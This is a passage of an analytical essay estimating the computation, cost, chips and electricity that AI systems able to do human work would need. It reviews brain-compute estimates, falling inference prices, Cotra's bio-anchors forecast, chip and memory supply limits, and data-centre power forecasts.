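The training estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 operations depends on the same brain figure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders got the lower end by assuming that a brain runs at up to 10^21 FLOP/s for thirty years. For the upper end, they started with an estimate from the chipmaker Cerebras of 8 × 10^26 operations for a model with as many weights as the brain has synapses. They multiplied it by 1,000 for the complexity of neurons, by 10,000 for the amount of data a person takes in, and by 10 because they didn't accept that the model could skip most of its weights.

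A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 10^24 operations in thirty years. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10^23 in 2020, and training many later models has taken more than 10^25. None of these models learned to do everything a thirty-year-old can. This low estimate for the brain therefore seems insufficient for training with current methods, even if it is more than enough for running a finished model.

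Part of the reason may be that AI learns from different data. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, nearly 100 times as much text as a person could read in thirty years of 16-hour days. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a person's senses deliver about 10^8 bits a second, or 5 × 10^16 bits by age thirty, which is 10,000 times as much as GPT-3 received. Much of this sensory data is repetitive, and nobody knows how much of it a mind needs.

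### What present systems use

A language model does about two operations per token for each weight it uses. Leading developers no longer publish the size of their models, so the following figures assume a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token. Such a model does 2 × 10^11 operations per token, or 10^13 FLOP/s at 50 tokens a second.

AI agents need more computation than this. Attention to the earlier text takes roughly 4 × layers × width × context length operations per token, where width is the number of values that represent a token inside the model. With 100 layers, a width of 12,000 and a context of 200,000 tokens, attention adds about 10^12 operations per token, five times as many as the weights require. This estimate is on the high side because many models use forms of attention that need fewer operations. An operator may also run several agents at once and have each attempt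 the task more than once.

| Setup | FLOP/s | How far below 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, short text | 10^13 | 10 million-fold |
| One agent, 200,000-token context | 6 × 10^13 | 1.7 million-fold |
| Ten such agents | 6 × 10^14 | 170,000-fold |
| Ten agents, every step done three times | 1.8 × 10^15 | 55,000-fold |

These figures count only the operations performed, but a chip's arithmetic units are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. If they are busy only a tenth of the time, the single agent occupies 0.6 of an H100, at about $1.50 an hour, and the setup in the last row occupies 18 H100s, at $45 an hour. Keeping the chips busier would reduce these costs without any change to the model.

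Prices let us check how much computation a model needs without guessing its size. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two strongest public models of late 2026. At $2.50 an hour, $40 rents enough H100 time for about 6 × 10^19 operations, or 6 × 10^13 per token. So unless Anthropic sells below cost, writing 50 tokens a second takes at most 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Newer chips do two or three times as much per dollar, which raises the limit but keeps it below 10^16.

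Small models need far less computation. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open model able to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the leading models by a year or less on several tests. Such a chip performs at most a few times 10^14 FLOP/s.

### What that computation can and can't do

Low computing needs matter for the argument only if the systems can do the work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" that. The model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. Mollick's definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs, which the contest's definition includes.

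In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its general index of AI ability. A month earlier, Epoch AI had found that leading models handle well-defined tasks reliably but fail at more open-ended ones. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion about research, though it calls its findings tentative because the sample was small.

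The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and human judges compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. The newest models complete substantially more of these projects acceptably than earlier ones did, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines this as the time a person would take to do tasks that the model can complete with a given probability, such as 50%. The 50% horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, which is nearly sevenfold growth a year, according to the METR data in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

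It is unclear whether the remaining weaknesses of AI systems, such as difficulty learning from experience, come from too little computation or from something else. Epoch AI had agents play a complicated card game repeatedly and take notes, but the agents seemed to struggle to learn from their notes. Detailed advice from an experienced player helped them achieve only 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives. This looks more like a fault in how the models learn or use information than a shortage of computation, though a much larger model might do better. Present systems are good evidence that a lot of office work takes less than 10^16 FLOP/s, but they don't show how much the rest would take.

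### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

The most careful published estimate comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*. They tracked the cost of reaching the same score on the same test from April 2024 to November 2025:

1. They collected the lowest available price per token for each model from archived web pages.
2. They multiplied it by the number of tokens the model used on the test. This matters because reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, can be cheap per token but expensive per question.
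3. They kept only models that offered good value, dropping any for which an earlier model had a better score at a lower price.
4. They fitted a curve that relates price to score and date. The part that depends on the date gives the yearly fall in price at a fixed score.

To separate the effect of better algorithms from other causes, they repeated this with open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. They then divided the result by the improvement in hardware.

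| Test | Yearly price fall, all licenses | 90% interval | Open-weight models only | After removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | – | – |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price each year, with algorithms accounting for about threefold. An earlier study estimated a fall of 10- to 1,000-fold a year. Gundlach's team thinks its own estimate is lower partly because it counted how many tokens each model used, and partly because it left out the technology's first years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

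In September 2026, Epoch AI gave a higher estimate, an average fall in price of 13-fold a year. The price fell faster in its example, where scoring 75% on a graduate-level science test went from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a fall of more than 80-fold a year.

The price of an ability seems to fall fastest soon after the ability first appears. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. This is a reason not to extend the fast rates for decades, since a model that is already small and cheap has less room to become smaller and cheaper.

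Tadepalli estimates that the computation needed falls 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5- to 7.5-fold, excluding price cuts and better chips. The estimate combines the GPQA result with three estimates based on training. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's most plausible path needed a 1,000- to 10,000-fold reduction in computation. The next table shows how long that reduction would take at each rate.

| Yearly fall in computation | Years to 1,000-fold | Years to 10,000-fold |
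|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 16 | 22 |
| 2.5-fold | 7.5 | 10 |
| 3.2-fold (GPQA Diamond) | 6 | 8 |
| 7.5-fold | 3.4 | 4.6 |

These rates describe how fast the computation needed for an ability falls once some AI has it. For work that no AI can yet do, the fall starts when the first system can do it, and from the amount of computation that system needs. A projection therefore can't simply start from 10^20 FLOP/s in 2023.

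### Do distillation and test preparation inflate the figures?

Distillation trains a small model on the output of a large one. Gundlach and colleagues count it as algorithmic progress, along with better training data and designs that use only part of a model's weights for each token. Buyers of the small model do save money, but somebody has to build the large model first. Distillation therefore lowers the cost of existing abilities but does little to lower the cost of reaching new ones.

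Developers also train small models for much longer than they would if they were minimizing the cost of training alone. This raises the one-time cost of training but lowers the cost of each use. It saves money overall when a model has many users, but it means that total cost has fallen less than the price of inference.

A more serious problem is that developers know which tests people watch and can train a small model on similar questions. That model may then match an older, larger one on science questions but still do worse on an unfamiliar job. The price of a given score would then fall faster than the price of useful work, and price data can't distinguish the two declines. SWE-bench is the one test here that resembles paid work, but it provides the weakest evidence, because its estimate rests on 13 data points and has an interval that includes no progress.

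The estimate also depends on which models are included. Without the filter for good value, the GPQA price of open-weight models fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than hardware improved. Gundlach and colleagues defend the filter by arguing that cost-conscious users pick the best-value model, and that developers build many of the others for different purposes, such as speed. The filter is reasonable for estimating the lowest price of a given ability, but choosing models by how well they did on a test for their price also tends to favor those that developers tuned for that test. I would treat threefold a year as a fair estimate for tests and a slightly high one for work.

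### The newest abilities cost more

The best available performance is getting more expensive, even as older abilities get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can happen at once. If the price of inference falls 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the best result costs 10 times as much as before.

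With the cost of the test held fixed, scores on GPQA Diamond improved at about half the measured rate, and the rest of the progress went along with higher spending. Spending mattered much less for progress in mathematics and software. OpenAI's o3 is an extreme case of high spending. At its highest setting, it cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. That would pay a person for 120 hours at $25 an hour, and people usually solve such a puzzle in minutes. If a puzzle takes someone six minutes, their pay is $2.50, and the price of using o3 would have to fall 1,200-fold to match it. That would take three to four and a half years if the price fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

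The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, improves AI largely by making it use more computation on each task, so users keep paying for the improvement. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI accepts that reasoning but replies that Ord underestimates how fast costs fall, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). A task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years if costs fell tenfold each year, or $2,000 if they fell fivefold.

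Denain and Ord are partly answering different questions. Denain's reply holds for any fixed task, so a high price at launch mostly just delays widespread use. Ord's concern applies to tasks the best models have only just learned to do, where the cost must not grow faster than the value of the work. Automating a task that takes a person twice as long saves twice the wages. Since METR's time horizon grows nearly sevenfold a year, AI at the limit of its ability gets cheaper per hour of human work only if the cost of its longest tasks grows more slowly than that. The 3- to 18-fold rise includes rates both below and above this threshold, although it comes from tests whose questions don't get longer.

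### Comparing the bill with a wage

At 50 tokens a second, Fable 5.2 generates 180,000 tokens an hour, which cost $7.20. An agent also rereads its context at every step. If it reads 10 million tokens in that hour, nearly all of them cached and billed at around a tenth of the normal price, the reading adds about $8. The total is roughly $15 an hour, below the $25 target. Without caching, it would be about $87.

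However, a model may do more or less work in an hour than a person does. Each hour of human work replaced costs about $2 if one agent does a person's full day of work in an hour, but $150 if it takes ten agents an hour to do what a person does in an hour. Many tasks aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), and a cheaper model is often good enough for simple ones.

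Failed attempts can cost more than computing. Suppose each attempt costs *a*, a person spends *c* worth of time checking it, and a share *p* of attempts succeed. The average cost of a finished task is then:

Cost = (*a* + *c*) / *p*

Suppose a task would cost $100 in wages, and each AI attempt costs $10 in computing and $12.50 in checking (half an hour at $25 an hour). If half the attempts succeed, a finished task costs $45. If a fifth succeed, it costs $112.50, more than paying the person. Free computing would cut that to $62.50, but if only a tenth succeed, checking alone costs $125. When AI is this unreliable, a 100,000-fold gain in hardware would help only if developers could use the extra computation to make it more reliable.

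### The input that went wrong in an earlier forecast

Cotra's 2020 report was also a forecast, and its record shows how much such forecasts depend on the efficiency of algorithms. It used several biological "anchors" to estimate the computation needed to train human-level AI, then compared this with the computation developers would have. Its central estimate for human-level AI was the 2050s. Scott Alexander's 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, argues that this now looks about twenty years too late, although most of the method has held up.

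The strange-looking anchors in Cotra's forecast did not cause its error. They ranged from the computation in one human lifetime to all the computation in the history of animal evolution, but the high and low ones roughly canceled out, so keeping only the most plausible one would barely have changed the forecast. Cotra was also close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper.

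Cotra's large error was in algorithms, the part of her model on which she wrote that she had spent the least time. She expected their efficiency to improve about 30% a year, but it improved about 200%, or threefold. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for human-level AI, because researchers can't directly optimize a task that nobody has yet achieved. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks, where more remains to improve, than on easy ones like matching the 2012 program.

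The forecast, combined with growth in computing, implied that developers' effective computation would rise 3.6-fold a year, but it rose 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of 600-fold and 140,000-fold. Astral Codex Ten cites a 2025 check by John Crox of Tom Davidson's later version of the model. With the measured rates, that version's predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

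These rates are for training. Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running finished models, which fell at a similar rate, about threefold a year. At that pace, the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about two years, which is one step on the ten-level scale of computing needs that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used for their 16% estimate. Hardware that improves 30% to 40% a year takes seven to nine years to achieve the same tenfold gain.

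## What would AI at global scale take in chips and power?

AI that is cheap to run could still be scarce, because companies have to make the chips and find the electricity. If each AI worker needs one H100, a billion workers would use about 44% of the world's electricity, or about 4% if chips became ten times as energy-efficient. Making the chips would probably take longer than powering them. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold a fiftieth of the computing capacity that a billion workers would need.

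### The chips sold so far

Analysts measure the combined computing power of different AI chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by an H100's, so one of Google's TPU v7 chips counts as about 2.3. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and about 16 million were in operation, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*.

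Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by then would take about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied each chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networks, cooling and other equipment. That comes to 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, close to the 1.4 kilowatts in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's electricity calculation. Actual consumption is lower because the chips don't all run at full power at once.

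The AI chip capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Sales in the last quarter of 2025 came to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, judging by the market shares in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total sold would reach about 53 million by the end of 2026. Google's chips have kept pace. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about twice Google's figure for the end of 2025.

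The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028. A billion H100-equivalents would fill about 270 sites of that size.

### A hundred million brains

At the top of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's brain estimate, one AI needs a million H100s. A hundred million such AIs would need 10^14 of them:

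10^8 AIs × 10^6 H100s × 1,400 watts = 1.4 × 10^17 watts

Sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. The planet absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 of that, so if the electricity came from any source other than sunlight, its waste heat would more than double the heat the Earth has to radiate and warm the planet by over 50°C.

The hundred million AIs would need 44,000 times as much electricity as the world uses, or 4,400 times as much at the lower brain estimate. Data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, about 1.5% of the world total, according to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*. The world therefore uses about 27,700 TWh a year, an average of 3.2 terawatts (trillion watts).

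Chip production couldn't meet this demand either. Forethought estimates that production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, but 10^14 H100s is 5 million times the capacity sold by the end of 2025.

If the high estimate of the brain's computation were right, each AI would still draw 14 kilowatts after a 100,000-fold gain in energy efficiency. An individual employer might be able to afford that, but a hundred million AI workers would draw 1.4 terawatts, or 44% of the world's electricity.

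### A billion workers with one chip each

Judging by present AI systems, the need would be much smaller. A single agent with a long context might use about 0.6 of an H100, so one H100-equivalent per worker is a reasonable round figure, though such an agent can't yet do most jobs in full.

At 1.4 kilowatts each, a billion of these AI workers would also draw 1.4 terawatts. Running nonstop, they would work 8.8 trillion hours a year, compared with the about 10 trillion hours of paid human work that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count.

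| Energy efficiency, compared with an H100 | Power for a billion AI workers | Share of world electricity | Multiple of the 30 GW for chips sold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1,400 GW | 44% | 47 |
| 10 times as high | 140 GW | 4.4% | 4.7 |
| 100 times as high | 14 GW | 0.4% | 0.5 |

Some of the first tenfold gain has already happened. Nvidia's Rubin is about three times as efficient as the H100 at 8-bit precision, and using it would bring the total to between 400 and 550 gigawatts. If efficiency keeps improving by a third a year, new chips will be ten times as efficient as the H100 around 2030.

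The result is proportional to how much computation each worker needs. If each worker took ten agents doing every step three times, it would need 18 H100s, and a billion workers would draw 25 terawatts, about eight times the world's electricity. Even with a 100-fold gain in energy efficiency, they would take 8% of it.

### Which chip parts are scarcest?

Better energy efficiency doesn't reduce the amount of computing capacity a billion workers need, but faster chips reduce the number of chips. Rubin counts as 8.75 H100-equivalents, so the job would take about 114 million of them. Applying the earlier figures for Nvidia's B200 gives a rough bill of materials:

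1. **Logic wafers.** If Rubin's dies have the same size and yield as the B200's, a wafer provides 19 chips, and 114 million chips take 6 million wafers.
2. **Memory.** If each chip carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, as Nvidia's B300 does, they need 33 billion gigabytes.

Epoch AI estimates that factories made 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers on 3- to 5-nanometer processes for 2025 chips. Four large AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 400,000 of them, or 12%. At those rates, factories could make six million wafers in less than two years, which would supply the four designers for 15 years.

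AI companies have much less room to take memory from others, because the same four designers already used over 90% of the high-bandwidth memory. The 2025 supply was worth about $31.6 billion, or about 2.1 billion gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte. At that rate, making enough memory for a billion workers would take nearly 16 years. Memory makers can convert production lines from ordinary DRAM, but high-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank CNAS.

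Advanced packaging was the other main bottleneck in 2025, and AI again used more than 90% of it. Packaging capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, but shortages still affect individual companies. CNAS reports that a packaging shortage led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from 4 million to 3 million.

In 2026 logic wafers became scarce too, although AI had used few of them the year before. The newest AI chips all need TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which also makes phone chips. CNAS reports that TSMC has run those lines at or above their planned capacity since late 2025. AI companies can outbid phone makers for some of that capacity, but any further supply depends on new factories, which take two to four years to build. TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, partly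 because earlier booms had left them with unneeded factories.

### Lithography machines and skilled staff

Every advanced chip factory needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes. ASML shipped 48 in 2025 and may ship 80 to 85 in 2027, according to *Chip Manufacturing Constraints as a Structural Barrier to Orbital Compute*. Longport reports that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects barely 100 a year by 2030, even with aggressive expansion.

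That limits growth, but it doesn't rule out a billion workers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that one machine can handle about 60,000 logic wafers a year if each wafer passes through it 20 times. At that rate, the machines built in 2030 alone could expose 6 million wafers a year. The real figure will be lower, because memory makers will take some of the machines and newer processes may need more passes.

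A shortage of skilled workers may take longer to overcome. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, 2025) concludes that such shortages make it unlikely that the chips built by 2034 will provide more than 10^36 operations in total, though it considers a large expansion from present output plausible.

An H100 doing 10^15 operations a second does about 3 × 10^22 a year, so reaching Negele and colleagues' ceiling of 10^36 operations would take 30 trillion H100s a full year. A billion workers with one H100 each would need 30,000 years to use that much, whereas the hundred million brain-sized AIs would use three times as much in a single year. If Negele and colleagues are right, staff shortages rule out the brain-sized AIs by 2034 but hardly affect the billion workers.

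### Forecasts of electricity use

Data centers of all kinds will use about 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Electricity use by AI-focused data centers would triple over the same period. The 2030 total would be about 3% of the world's electricity, or an average of 108 gigawatts. A billion AI workers on chips ten times as efficient as the H100 would need 1.3 times that much power.

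The official American forecast is steeper. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, expect American data centers to use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, up from 192 TWh in 2024. Their range is 521 to 843 TWh. Of the uncertainties they tested separately, the most important is how busy inference servers are and how much power those servers draw when idle.

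The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. If both central estimates are right, data centers outside the United States will use about 300 TWh in 2030, only a third more than in 2024. If American use reaches the top of its forecast range, the IEA's global total leaves about 107 TWh for the rest of the world, less than half of what it used in 2024, so either the IEA's forecast is too low or the upper American scenarios are too high. Even past use is uncertain. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* compares the IEA's estimate of 485 TWh for 2025 with another of 788 TWh, though the higher figure includes cryptocurrency mining.

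AI's electricity demand is concentrated enough to strain individual grids long before it strains the world's supply. About 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Epoch AI. If that share held for the billion workers at ten times the H100's efficiency, those in the United States would draw about 100 gigawatts, or 16% of the electricity that Smith and colleagues' figures imply for the country in 2030. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gets the same 100 gigawatts for American AI data centers by extending the current trend to the end of the decade.

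Connecting that much power on time is harder than generating it. Developers wait years for grid connections, so many plan to burn gas on site instead. But gas turbines have also become scarce, because orders rose 70% in 2025. The IEA found that a site without grid power needs generating capacity 30–70% above its demand to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. It expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts of data-center power by 2030.

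Operators could get connected to the grid sooner by using less power at peak times. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that if American data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, all of it at peak times, the existing grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts. Few operators do this yet, because idle chips are expensive. But they can afford to pay well above the usual price for electricity, because it is a small part of the cost of computing. Power was the most common limit on new AI capacity in 2024 and 2025, according to CNAS, and chips replaced it in 2026.

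### Can the buyers keep paying?

If a dollar buys 49% more computing capacity each year, spending has to rise by 68% a year for total capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year.

Epoch AI found that capital spending by the five biggest buyers, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, grew about 70% a year from 2023 to early 2026, while their operating cash flow grew 23%. On those trends, their combined spending would exceed their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already reached that point, and Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. The cash Amazon had left after investment fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026).

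Companies can spend more than they take in as long as others will fund them. All five are profitable, and Alphabet recently raised $85 billion by selling shares, as The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports. A study of Anthropic's expansion, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

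Analysts nevertheless expect capital spending by the largest cloud companies to level off after 2027. In figures from Vanguard, it rises from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays close to that level through 2030.

The difference greatly affects the billion-worker case. If sales of computing capacity keep growing 2.5-fold a year, total capacity passes a billion H100-equivalents early in 2030. It grows more slowly if spending follows Vanguard's figures, chips keep their share of that spending, and a dollar buys 30–49% more capacity each year. Under those assumptions, the total reaches 0.4 to 0.7 billion by the end of 2030 and passes a billion between 2031 and 2033. Neither estimate subtracts chips that wear out.

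At about $15,000 per H100-equivalent, roughly what buyers of Nvidia's GB200 pay, the chips for a billion AI workers would cost $15 trillion. Investors won't provide that much without evidence of a return. But if each AI worker earned $2 an hour around the clock, together they would bring in more than $15 trillion a year, so funding depends mostly on whether AI can do work that people will pay for.

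### The 46% estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 46% chance that the world could build enough chips and power plants by 2043, assuming the earlier steps in their forecast succeeded. They imagined a future chip, the "X100", with 100 times the H100's computing power at the same price and power use. They worked out how many of these chips AI would need to do 10% of the world's paid work.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
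|---|---|---|
| Wafers for inference | 300,000 | 30 million |
| Power for inference | 30 GW | 3,000 GW |
| Wafers for training | 20,000 | 1 billion |
| Power for training | 2 GW | 100,000 GW |

The 46% comes largely from the width of these ranges. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders spread their guesses evenly across five orders of magnitude, with a tail at each end. They thought the low end would be easy and the high end nearly impossible.

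AI chips already use as many wafers and as much power as the low estimates call for, but they are not yet good enough. They used about 400,000 advanced wafers in 2025, and all the chips sold by then need about 30 gigawatts, the same as the low estimate. That estimate depends on a 100-fold better chip, which does not yet exist. It also assumes 10^16 FLOP/s per worker, ten times what one H100 delivers.

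Production has also grown much faster than they expected. They estimated that Nvidia was making about a million A100-equivalents a year in early 2023. By the end of 2025 it was selling 3 million H100-equivalents a quarter. An H100 is equivalent to about three A100s, so output had grown nearly 40-fold. Their projection, which they considered "aggressive", extended Nvidia's earlier revenue growth of about 50% a year and would have roughly tripled output over the same period.

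They did foresee how such a jump could happen, noting that Nvidia used only about 0.5% of leading-edge wafers and could in theory grow 100-fold by taking capacity from phones and laptops. AI has now used much of that room to grow. Going from 12% of the wafers to all of them would add another factor of eight, and further growth would have to come from new factories or better chips. The build-out since 2023 therefore justifies a probability well above 46% if AI's needs are near the low end, but it is little evidence of whether the world could ever meet the high estimates.

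### Why efficiency hasn't reduced power use

The savings in the billion-worker table assume that the number of workers stays fixed. In practice, people use more of something when it gets cheaper, which is called the rebound effect. If the cost and energy of a task both fall by a factor *F*, and *ε* measures how strongly demand responds to price, then:

Change in use = *F*^*ε*

Change in total energy = *F*^(*ε* − 1)

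Total energy use falls if *ε* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. A tenfold gain cuts energy use by about two-thirds if *ε* is 0.5 and roughly triples it if *ε* is 1.5.

So far, total energy use has risen. The IEA says that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but electricity use by AI-focused data centers still grew 50% in 2025. If energy per task fell tenfold that year, the amount of AI work, measured in tasks of the old kind, must have grown about 15-fold. If lower cost explained all of that growth, *ε* would be about 1.2.

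That is probably too high, because AI also got better and attracted users who would not have wanted the older models at any price. The work also came to include agents and video generators, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text question.

Epoch AI found that the power drawn by a dollar's worth of AI chips has stayed roughly constant, because computing per watt and computing per dollar have improved at about the same rate. Total power therefore rises with spending, even as chips become more efficient. During the 2026 shortage, buyers have also kept using old chips instead of retiring them. The rent for an H100 rose about 30% between November 2025 and April 2026, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*.

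After a 100-fold gain in efficiency, the 30 gigawatts that could run every AI chip sold by 2025 would be enough for about 2 billion AI workers. Companies would have a reason to run that many if they could find the work and the chips, so AI's power use would be unlikely to shrink to 14 gigawatts.
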